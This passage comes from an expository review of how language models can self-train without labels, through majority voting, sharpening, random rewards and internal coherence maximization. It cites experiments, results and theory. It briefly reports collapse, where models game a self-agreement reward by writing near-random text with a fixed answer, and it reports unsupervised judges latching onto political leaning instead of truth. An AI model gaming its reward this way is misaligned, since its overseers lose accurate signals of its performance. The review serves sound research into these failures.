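A positive gap gives the generator room to improve but doesn't by itself improve the judge. The earlier judge accepted 32 of 40 right answers and 18 of 60 wrong ones. Suppose training teaches the generator to produce exactly the accepted answers, in the same proportions. The new generator is then right 64% of the time (32 of 50). If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it now accepts everything, because the generator no longer produces answers the judge would reject. The gap is therefore zero after one round, and accuracy stays at 64%.

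The judge gives the same verdicts as before but looks worse, because it now accepts all of the generator's wrong answers instead of 30% of them. The only wrong answers left are the ones it always accepted. If its errors had been random, changing with every reading, a second round would have raised accuracy to 83%, and further rounds would have brought it close to 100%. Real judges make both systematic and random errors, which fits a gap that takes two or three rounds to close.

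In Song and colleagues' experiments, the same model generated and judged the answers, so its verdicts could also change. But the gap would have closed in much the same way whether the verdicts got better, got worse or stayed the same, so its closing doesn't show that the model became a better judge. The same caution applies to *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), in which a model criticised its own answers and trained on its corrections without seeing any reference solutions. It then got 29.8% of problems right at the first attempt, compared with 23.7% for a model trained only on rewards for correct answers. This is a clear gain in solving problems, but the comparison doesn't measure how well the model judges answers.

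Some theory takes an improving judge for granted. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the generator and the judge by two quantities, U_s and U_v, for which lower is better. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE,

where E grows with the gap and α is larger than β. Suppose U_s starts at 1.0 and U_v at 0.8, and training stops when they meet. If β is zero, the judge stays put and they meet at 0.8. If β is half of α, they meet at 0.6. How far the model can get beyond its first judge therefore depends entirely on β, and the equations don't say where a positive β would come from. Sun and colleagues did find that both quantities fell in their experiments. But their U_v measures how confident the model is in the answers that survive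 filtering, so it can fall because the generator has become surer of itself, with no change in the accuracy of its verdicts.

### How a better generator could make a better judge

The most direct way for a model to judge an answer is to solve the problem itself and compare. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems and never gives the same wrong answer twice. As a judge, it accepts half of the right answers and rejects all the wrong ones, so it is correct 75% of the time when right and wrong answers are equally common. If it learns to solve 70% of the problems, its accuracy as a judge rises to 85%.

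*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models judging an answer often write their own solution first. On hard problems, when they rejected a right answer, their own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time. Across 15 models, better solvers were also better judges on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard problems judging improved little or not at all with solving ability. The models also differed in size and training, so these comparisons don't show that improving a model's solving improves its judging.

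The method also fails when the model repeats its mistake, because the wrong answer then matches its own. Lu and colleagues found that better solvers were more accurate judges overall but accepted more of the wrong answers that they or closely related models had written. In a closed loop, the judge has to assess answers from these same sources.

A second possibility is that solving and judging share skills, so that training one improves the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, either only to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions, and then had them judge another model's solutions. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models' verdicts.

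| Model size (weights) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve judging, but their results support this only for the two smaller models. The largest model's judging improved almost as much from training to solve as from training to judge. Training to judge improved solving more consistently, and models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve. Both kinds of training used an answer key, so both relied on information from outside the model.

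Evidence from stronger models is mixed too. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after the training that turns them into reasoning models. After training, the models were better at judging other families' answers but gained less from judging their own. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compared how well recent models wrote and judged proofs, using 31 problems. Skill at writing proofs barely predicted overall skill at judging them (rank correlation 0.21), but strongly predicted how often a model rejected invalid proofs (0.78). For self-training, rejecting invalid proofs is more useful than accepting valid ones, because every wrong answer the judge accepts becomes a training example. The strongest writers weren't the best judges overall, partly because one of them, GPT-5.5, also rejected many valid proofs.

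Finally, a better generator could provide better practice material. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by a weak model but only 17% of those written by a strong one. The weak model's answers often contradicted themselves, while the strong model's mistakes appeared in otherwise coherent arguments. A judge trained on the strong model's mistakes could learn to catch errors it now misses. Chen and colleagues trained on fresh answers from the current model at every step, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. They did not compare this with training on old answers, so it is unknown how much the fresh ones helped. Their training also relied on an answer key to show which answers were wrong, and in a closed loop the model would have to supply those labels itself.

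## Majority voting: a model trained on its own most common answer

A model can label its own answers by answering each question many times and treating the most common final answer as correct. The vote serves as the judge, so an answer is accepted if it matches the most common one and rejected otherwise. Voting needs final answers that a script can compare, such as numbers, so most of the experiments use mathematics problems.

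The best-known version comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, which is short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the same questions that will later test it, but without their answers. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a script extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
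3. The script keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The votes in the next round come from the updated model, so this judge is co-moving. No reward depends on whether an answer is correct, and the loop is closed as long as nobody uses the answer key to choose the settings. Doing so is tempting because bad settings can make a run fail. Some of Zuo and colleagues' runs failed because of an unsuitable batch size or sampling temperature (how random the model's choice of words is).

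On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard school-competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what the model reached when trained on the true answers to those problems. On graduate-level science questions, the change in accuracy across six models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. Science questions depend more on facts, which may be why voting helped less.

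Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems were also the longest, averaging 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072. It was probably often failing to finish, or to state its answer in a form the script could read. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its solutions to them averaged 624 tokens.

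### When the majority is right

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five voters is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

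If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%. Adding voters moves the two figures further apart, to about 95% and 5% with 65 voters.

The right answer can win with much less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered among many other answers. On AIME 2024, the most common answer of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B made up only 16.6% of its answers, but it was correct on 37% of the problems, about three times the accuracy of a single attempt.

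Condorcet's theorem assumes independent votes, but repeated answers from one model share its misunderstandings, so on some questions most of them are wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of its two-answer questions and 40% of the time on the other half, so that a single attempt is right 60% of the time on average. A majority of five votes is right 94% of the time on the first half and 32% on the second. The average is 63%, compared with the 68% that Condorcet's theorem predicts for independent votes. With a very large number of votes, the model gets the whole first half right and the whole second half wrong, so its accuracy falls to 50%, lower than that of a single attempt.

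The size of the majority gives some indication of whether its answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-3B attempted each MATH-500 problem 64 times, frequent answers were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either. On some questions the pseudo-label also depends on chance, because a new set of samples may have a different most common answer, as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

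### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the puzzle that the data processing inequality poses. Their answer is that the model has "hidden knowledge" that is hard to get at, and that self-training extracts it. They call this sharpening. Let r be a self-reward, meaning any score for an answer y to a question x that comes from the starting model alone. A sharpened model gives, at least approximately, the answer with the highest score:

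sharpened answer to x ≈ the y that maximises r(y | x).

The self-reward could be the model's verdict as a judge, but Huang and colleagues mostly study a simpler one, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. Calculating this for a given answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest value can be very hard. For example, suppose a model starts with word A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each answer that starts with A has a probability of 6%. It starts with word B 40% of the time and then continues in the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely word at each step leads to A and misses the most likely answer. In the worst case the search is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every model and question.

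Huang and colleagues therefore regard the gain as computational rather than statistical. The model learns nothing new about the world, but training stores the result of a search that takes a lot of computation in its weights, so a single attempt is enough later. Voting fits this description well. Many different solutions can lead to the same final answer, and no single attempt adds up their probabilities, but sixty-four attempts give an estimate of the total.

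They also tested the idea without training, by having seven models generate 50 answers to each question and keeping the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. This often worked better than choosing the most likely word at each step, and the models they went on to train on the selected answers also improved. But the method can only find answers that the starting model produces reasonably often. It also relies on the answers with higher probability being better, which the definition does not guarantee.

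He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this means for majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer. Training rewards agreement with that answer and penalises moving away from the current model, with β as the strength of the penalty. If each round of training runs until it reaches the best compromise, the new probability is

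p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, about 2.72. An answer at 60% rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer at 60% rises just as fast. Real training makes only part of this change in each round, but He et al. prove that p still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every round raises its probability.

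If the theorem held for every question, training on majority votes could not raise a model's accuracy above that of the first vote. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% on seven questions out of ten, while on the other three a wrong answer has 60% and the right one 40%. A single attempt is right 54% of the time at first. After long training it is right 70% of the time, the same as the first vote.

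Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded this ceiling. On problems from another school competition, the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single-answer accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its first 16-answer vote. The majority answers must therefore have changed during training, although the theorem assumes they stay fixed. This is plausible because the model uses the same weights for every question. If it learns on one question to finish its solutions, it will finish more of them on others, and its votes there will change.

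Experiments by He and colleagues on single problems support both parts of this account. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence in its whole solution rather than for agreement with a vote. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

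They then trained the model separately on each of six problems where its most confident solution was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems nevertheless went from wrong to right. These were the same two problems it had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly, and its most confident solutions to them had usually been right already. This shows that training on wrong answers can bring out knowledge the model has about other problems, but not how often this happens.

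A further experiment did use voting, on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet the model's scores on two sets of competition problems went up, so correct labels cannot explain the gain.

### Early gains, later collapse

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems from the DAPO collection, training on the majority answer at first worked as well as training on the true answers, or better. Then accuracy fell while agreement with the majority kept rising. They varied four settings for voting and for four rewards based on the model's confidence, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers, and rewarding low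 uncertainty per word led to repetition, while voting declined more gradually.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had found the same rise and fall with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the model was trained on DAPO, its accuracy on held-out problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, although on two other training sets voting matched the best scores from true labels. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This maximizes the reward because all the votes agree, but a pseudo-label that is the same for every question contains no information about which answer is right.

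Three changes helped. The first was to stop training at the peak, which Shafayat and colleagues found using true labels for 1% of the problems, a small outside signal. The second was to train on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse even when they picked those problems by the size of the majority, without true labels. The third was to generate all the pseudo-labels before training and keep them fixed. This worked about as well as updating the labels and was more stable, so in this case the gain didn't depend on the judge improving during training.

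Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. In He and colleagues' tests, training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps was stable, while training on 512 or more was not. They suggest that with few problems the model memorises an answer to each without changing its general behaviour. This makes voting safer on a small test set, which is where Zuo and colleagues used it.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact explanation. In this simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem i is

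z_i = u_i + λv.

Here u_i affects only that problem, while v affects all of them, with strength λ. In a language model, v might be a preference for a certain number or format. With N problems, each u_i gets only 1/N of the training signal, but v gets some from every problem. The more problems there are, the longer it takes the model to settle on an answer to each one, and the longer a small shared push has to grow. It grows while the problems are undecided, which for votes among three samples means that each answer has a probability between 21% and 79%. Collapse sets in above roughly

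N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where δ is the size of the first random push and G is smaller for models that start out more confident. In one set of simulations the threshold was about 536 problems.

Ding tested this on a small network whose task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the network's answer, so training could not push every answer in the same direction. That version never collapsed, but almost every run did when Ding added a strong enough shared bias. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in a small network, but the theory is weaker as a forecast. Using measurements of the untrained network, it predicted correctly in 71% of cases whether most runs would collapse, and most of the errors were collapses it missed. A bonus for giving both answers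 equally often kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance.

He and colleagues contrast voting with rewards that come from checking an answer. They used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 2 × 3 × 4 to make 24. Checking an expression is easier than finding one because it takes only a short calculation rather than a search. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights wrote expressions and then judged them, and their verdicts served as rewards. Both models solved more puzzles than they did when rewarded for confidence. For a time, the generator found expressions that the judge wrongly accepted, and the verdicts became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising.

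He and colleagues call this an external reward, although the checker was the model itself. What sets it apart from voting is that each verdict comes from a calculation about the answer, not from how often the model gives it. As with AlphaZero, the rules settle the verdict and computation can find it. The wording of the instruction also mattered. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. (Programs that run code or check proofs are a firmer outside source of verdicts, though researchers disagree about whether training on them adds abilities or only sharpens existing ones.)

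### Rewards that contain no information

If a model improves after training on its own votes, it is tempting to conclude that the votes told it something. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran the experiment that puts this in doubt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones, and Shao and colleagues reported these gains on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
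|---|---|
| Agreement with the true answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority | 27.1 |
| Training on a single example | 26.0 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The random reward is the cleanest control. Choosing labels that are certain to be wrong requires knowing the right answers, so those labels do depend on the truth, even though they point away from it. A coin flip doesn't. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, state this formally:

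I(R; C | H, X) = 0,

where R is the reward, C is whether the answer was correct, X is the question and H is everything that happened earlier in training. Whatever the model gains, the rewards have not told it which answers are right.

Researchers disagree about where the gain comes from. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word. If the limit is 20%, a word at 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 2% can only rise to 2.4%. They argue that random rewards therefore tend to strengthen habits the model already has. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and the frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90% under random rewards. If solutions in that style are right more often, accuracy rises even though no reward depended on it. Other models, such as Llama 3 and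 OLMo-2, often gained nothing.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping makes the outputs less varied, but that alone did not improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This may explain why strong models avoid damage, but not, by itself, why they improve.

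Third, the models may have seen the test problems before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test whose problems had not leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the effect in Qwen2.5 to a switch from reasoning to recall.

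Memorised tests can't fully explain the gains, however, because Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining on general text and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused data. When both were trained on the later copy's solutions with the same random rewards, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The later copy seems to have had abilities that it wasn't yet using, and almost any training in the right setting could bring some of them out. The setting mattered. With questions made of random tokens, another OLMo-2 copy improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never got above 23% without it.

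Results from random rewards vary so much between runs that the best ones can be misleading. In one condition, the later copy went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Picking the best of 16 runs by test score can add as many as four bits of outside information. At some later points in OLMo-2's training, random rewards made the model worse on average.

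Low starting scores can also exaggerate a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardised results. The same problem may affect *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026), which rewarded Qwen3-8B only for short answers. The model's average accuracy rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% it reached with true labels. It also improved from 9.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2026, which came out after the model did, so it can't have memorised those problems. But before training it scored only 7.7% on AIME 2024 in a mode that lets it reason at length, whereas Zuo and colleagues measured 26.9% for the same model with that mode off. Many of its long answers probably ran out of space, in which case the reward for short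 answers mainly taught it to finish.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting gained 27.1 points, which was 5.7 more than random rewards gained. The 5.7-point difference is a better guide to what the votes contributed, though only a rough one, since the two kinds of training may improve different things. The votes may matter more in other models. Zuo and colleagues report a gain of 15.1 points on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B, and random rewards often do nothing for Llama models. Even there, the votes came from the model itself, so they added computation and not information about the world.

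### What happens to the judge

All of these gains are in answering, but Zuo and colleagues also score the vote as a judge on AIME 2024. At the start, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". Even when the pseudo-label is wrong, most wrong answers differ from it and correctly receive a reward of 0.

The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, because only about 13% of the model's answers were right and a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 87%. The errors also fall where they do the most harm. Suppose that in ten attempts the right answer comes up once, one wrong answer comes up twice, and seven other wrong answers come up once each. The repeated answer wins the vote. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but training now favours a wrong answer and makes the right one less likely, along with the rest.

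As the model gets better at answering, its votes can also improve. In Zuo and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vote and single answers both became more accurate. Shafayat and colleagues, who also trained on test questions, found smaller gains in the vote. In longer training the trend reverses. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that pseudo-label accuracy kept falling before the model's performance collapsed. Leaving out the wrong pseudo-labels prevented the collapse, but identifying them requires an answer key.

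Even when sharpening succeeds, it makes the vote less useful as a judge. Before training, the size of the majority is evidence of whether the answer is right, so an answer with 90% of the votes deserves more trust than one with 30%. As training drives every majority towards 100%, that difference disappears, and nearly every answer the model writes matches the majority and is accepted. Single answers may be more accurate than before, but the size of the majority no longer helps identify which ones are likely to be wrong.

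The trained model did not judge answers from another source in any of these experiments, so they don't show whether it would do that better than before.

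## Making labels agree with one another: internal coherence

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) compares a model's verdicts on many different questions and looks for a set that fits together, whereas majority voting compares the model's repeated answers to a single question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed ICM mainly at Anthropic and describe it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It tests more directly than majority voting whether a judge can improve itself, because the labels are verdicts ("this solution is correct") and Wen and colleagues checked the resulting model's verdicts on other items against the ground truth.

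### Searching for labels that fit

The method starts with a set of unlabelled items. Each item x is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, and needs a label y, true or false. The first part of the score for a complete labelling D is its mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items).

To calculate each term, a script puts the other labelled items into the prompt as examples and reads off the probability that the model gives to yᵢ. The sum is high if the model could guess every label from the rest. But this has a trivial solution, because if every label is "true", each one is easy to guess. The second part, I(D), therefore counts contradictions, meaning pairs of labels that break a simple rule. For mathematics, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right. For comparisons, A can't be better than B while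 B is better than A. The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α is between 20 and 50.

With 2,560 items there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, so the script searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to eight items.
2. It picks an item, which may or may not have a label already, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels.
3. If this contradicts another label, it tries the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keeps the one with the best score.
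4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search, so that bad changes become less and less likely to survive.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, on average two to four times per item. The model then trains on the labels or reads them as examples in its prompt. The initial labels are random, but later steps can revise them, so accuracy fell only moderately even when Wen and colleagues made them all wrong.

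### Results against true and human labels

Wen and colleagues used four tasks: checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 base models that learned from three kinds of labels. The reference labels are the true ones, except on Alpaca, where one person labeled each item.

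| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Blog posts | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

Without examples or training, the same models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. The ground truth for Alpaca is a majority vote of four people, so scores there measure agreement with typical human taste.

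The contradiction rules add a little outside information, since people wrote them and they are true of the task. Without the contradiction rule, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every item the same label. On TruthfulQA, dropping the rule made the results only moderately worse.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM labels with true labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The models did better with the ICM labels. This suggests that labels mainly show the model which of its existing concepts to apply, and that labels that follow one of those concepts do this more clearly than labels with random errors.

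In a larger test, they trained one judge based on Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs of replies with ICM labels, and another on the same pairs with Anthropic's human labels. They then used each judge to train an assistant. A third judge, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the two assistants about equally overall. The assistant trained with the ICM judge did better in chat and safety and worse in mathematics and coding. But the ICM judge was less accurate on RewardBench, on average, than the judge trained on human labels. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, most of the judges scored close to chance, while the judge trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The human labels evidently contained information that the search could not get out of the model.

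Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the task was to pick the poem this person would prefer from two, only one of which mentioned it. ICM did no better than guessing. The rule is simple, but nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun. In their words, the concept isn't "salient" to the model.

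### How much of the gain comes from the search

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing these results in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026). With the official code and settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 items. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then fell back to 60%. To stop at the peak, they would have needed true labels to measure accuracy.

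They then tested simpler methods on the same data. Putting two examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between no examples and many examples with true labels. Even with random labels, examples show the model the task and the form of the verdict. On GSM8K, however, accuracy reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with true labels. A second method used the model's own predictions as examples for the next round and removed contradictions after each round. It closed 83–100% of the gap. Most of the gain therefore doesn't need ICM's elaborate search, although feeding predictions back probably raises mutual predictability indirectly.

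Two details make the original gains look larger than they should. The prompts in the ICM code ended with a stray space, which may have lowered the starting scores. On TruthfulQA, the script used the true labels to decide which answers contradicted one another. Two answers had to get the same label if their true labels matched, and different labels if they didn't. Six answers to a question can be labelled in 64 ways, but this rule allows only two, so if the model is sure about one answer, the rule determines the other five labels. The TruthfulQA result is therefore weak evidence for a closed loop.

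When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, training on true labels gained roughly another 10 percentage points. Their unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. We would expect this pattern if the model's own labels only bring out information it already has, while true labels keep adding more. However, they did not run ICM itself at the larger size.

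Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei had more success with ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, where they applied it to moral judgments with four open models. On everyday moral questions, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. On questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, it rose only from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. The ground truth here is annotators' judgments, which a model could have learned from text.

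ICM also reportedly cut errors from 12% to 4% on a test of whether models affirm human rights for people of different groups. This result is harder to interpret because the test counts an error whenever a model doesn't affirm a right. A judge that marks every statement "true" would therefore get a perfect score, and ICM's known failure is giving everything the same label.

### When another concept is more salient than truth

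The failure on the sun poems is easy to notice because accuracy stays at chance. A search could also settle on a different concept from the one people wanted and produce confident, consistent labels for it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for this second failure. It tested the method of feeding predictions back, which takes less compute than ICM and had produced labels of similar accuracy, along with several methods that read verdicts from a model's internal activations. It did not test ICM itself.

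One data set consisted of political statements, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the labels that nearly every method produced matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. In another test, the prompt for each mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, while adding punctuation to a solution usually lowered it by less than 5.

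The methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions that are neither true nor false, they were roughly as confident in their labels for the opinions as in those for the mathematics. In a real application without true labels, nobody would see these errors.

### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, aₙ to different questions as

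χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. In their example, a model answers two questions about sauces. It gives a probability of 30% to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. On each question separately, mayonnaise loses by 30% to 35%. Taken together, though, mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

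An efficient code uses about −log₂ P bits to record a set of answers with probability P, which here means 1.74 bits for mayonnaise on both and 2.51 for each of the others. The most coherent set is therefore the one with the shortest description under the model's probabilities. Statisticians call this kind of preference regularization. It penalises complicated hypotheses so that a learner doesn't fit chance patterns in its data.

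ICM's score is closely related to coherence but differs from it because it measures how well each label can be predicted from all the others, not only from the earlier ones. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to two claims both being true and 10% to both being false. Each label then follows with certainty from the other, so both labellings have the same mutual predictability, but the first has higher coherence.

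Qiu and colleagues prove two main results. The first concerns N items with true labels, drawn at random from the full set. With probability at least 1 − δ, a labelling's accuracy on the full set differs from its accuracy on those items by at most

√((2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N),

where b = −χ is the length of its description in bits. For a description of 100 bits and δ = 5%, the limit is 32 percentage points with 1,000 true labels and 10 points with 10,000. Shorter descriptions give tighter limits.

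The second result concerns which model to use for measuring descriptions, called the prior. It assumes a method that maximises accuracy on the true labels minus the penalty above. Let Q be the distribution that the true answers come from, P the prior, and L = log₂(1/δ). Then, with probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen labelling is at least about

E_Q[accuracy] − √(2L/N) − √(2/(NL)) · (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)).

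(The published formula has the opposite sign in front of H(Q), but this seems to be a slip and doesn't affect the conclusion.) The prior appears only in KL(Q‖P), the average number of extra bits needed to describe answers from Q with a code designed for P, so the best prior is the one closest to Q. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is the pretrained model, because it has learned from the largest sample of data. In their view, the supervision was already in the prior.

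That agrees with the data processing inequality, but the proof supports only part of the answer. Its bound holds only if L is much larger than the description length. For a description of 100 bits, L might have to be 1,000, and then the second term alone subtracts 45 percentage points, even with 10,000 true labels. Qiu and colleagues warn that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best in practice, and they did not compare their method with other kinds of regularization.

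The theorem also includes true labels, which ICM does not use. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone gives the same result in the long run if the prior was already trained on true labels and the number of new questions is right. Their argument relies on two approximations they have not proved. The framework also assumes that the order of the examples does not matter. This holds for ideal Bayesian reasoning but only roughly for language models, and nobody has worked out how large the error is.

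Finally, the claim about the best prior relies on treating pretraining text as a sample of true answers. A pretrained model closely approximates what people write, including their misconceptions. Qiu and colleagues reply that most coherent falsehoods contradict something else in the pretraining data and so score badly. They require the truth to be more coherent than an average set of answers from the model. But that isn't enough for a method that picks the most coherent set, because a false set can be more coherent than the true one even when the true one is well above average.

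Small experiments by Qiu and colleagues show both a benefit and a risk of making a model's answers more coherent. A model with a billion weights improved from about 30% to 40% on held-out mathematics problems after using its own most coherent answers as examples. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions to make them fit together. After 2,048 rounds, it answered the scientific questions in the style of the emotional ones, and described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The answers had become more coherent in style, which has nothing to do with whether they were true. Qiu and colleagues say they picked a case where the effect was especially clear.

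### Whether agreement indicates truth

According to the coherence theory of justification, which philosophers have long debated, beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The best-known objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, is that every coherent system of beliefs could have equally coherent but incompatible alternatives. Most coherence theorists therefore give a special role to beliefs close to experience.

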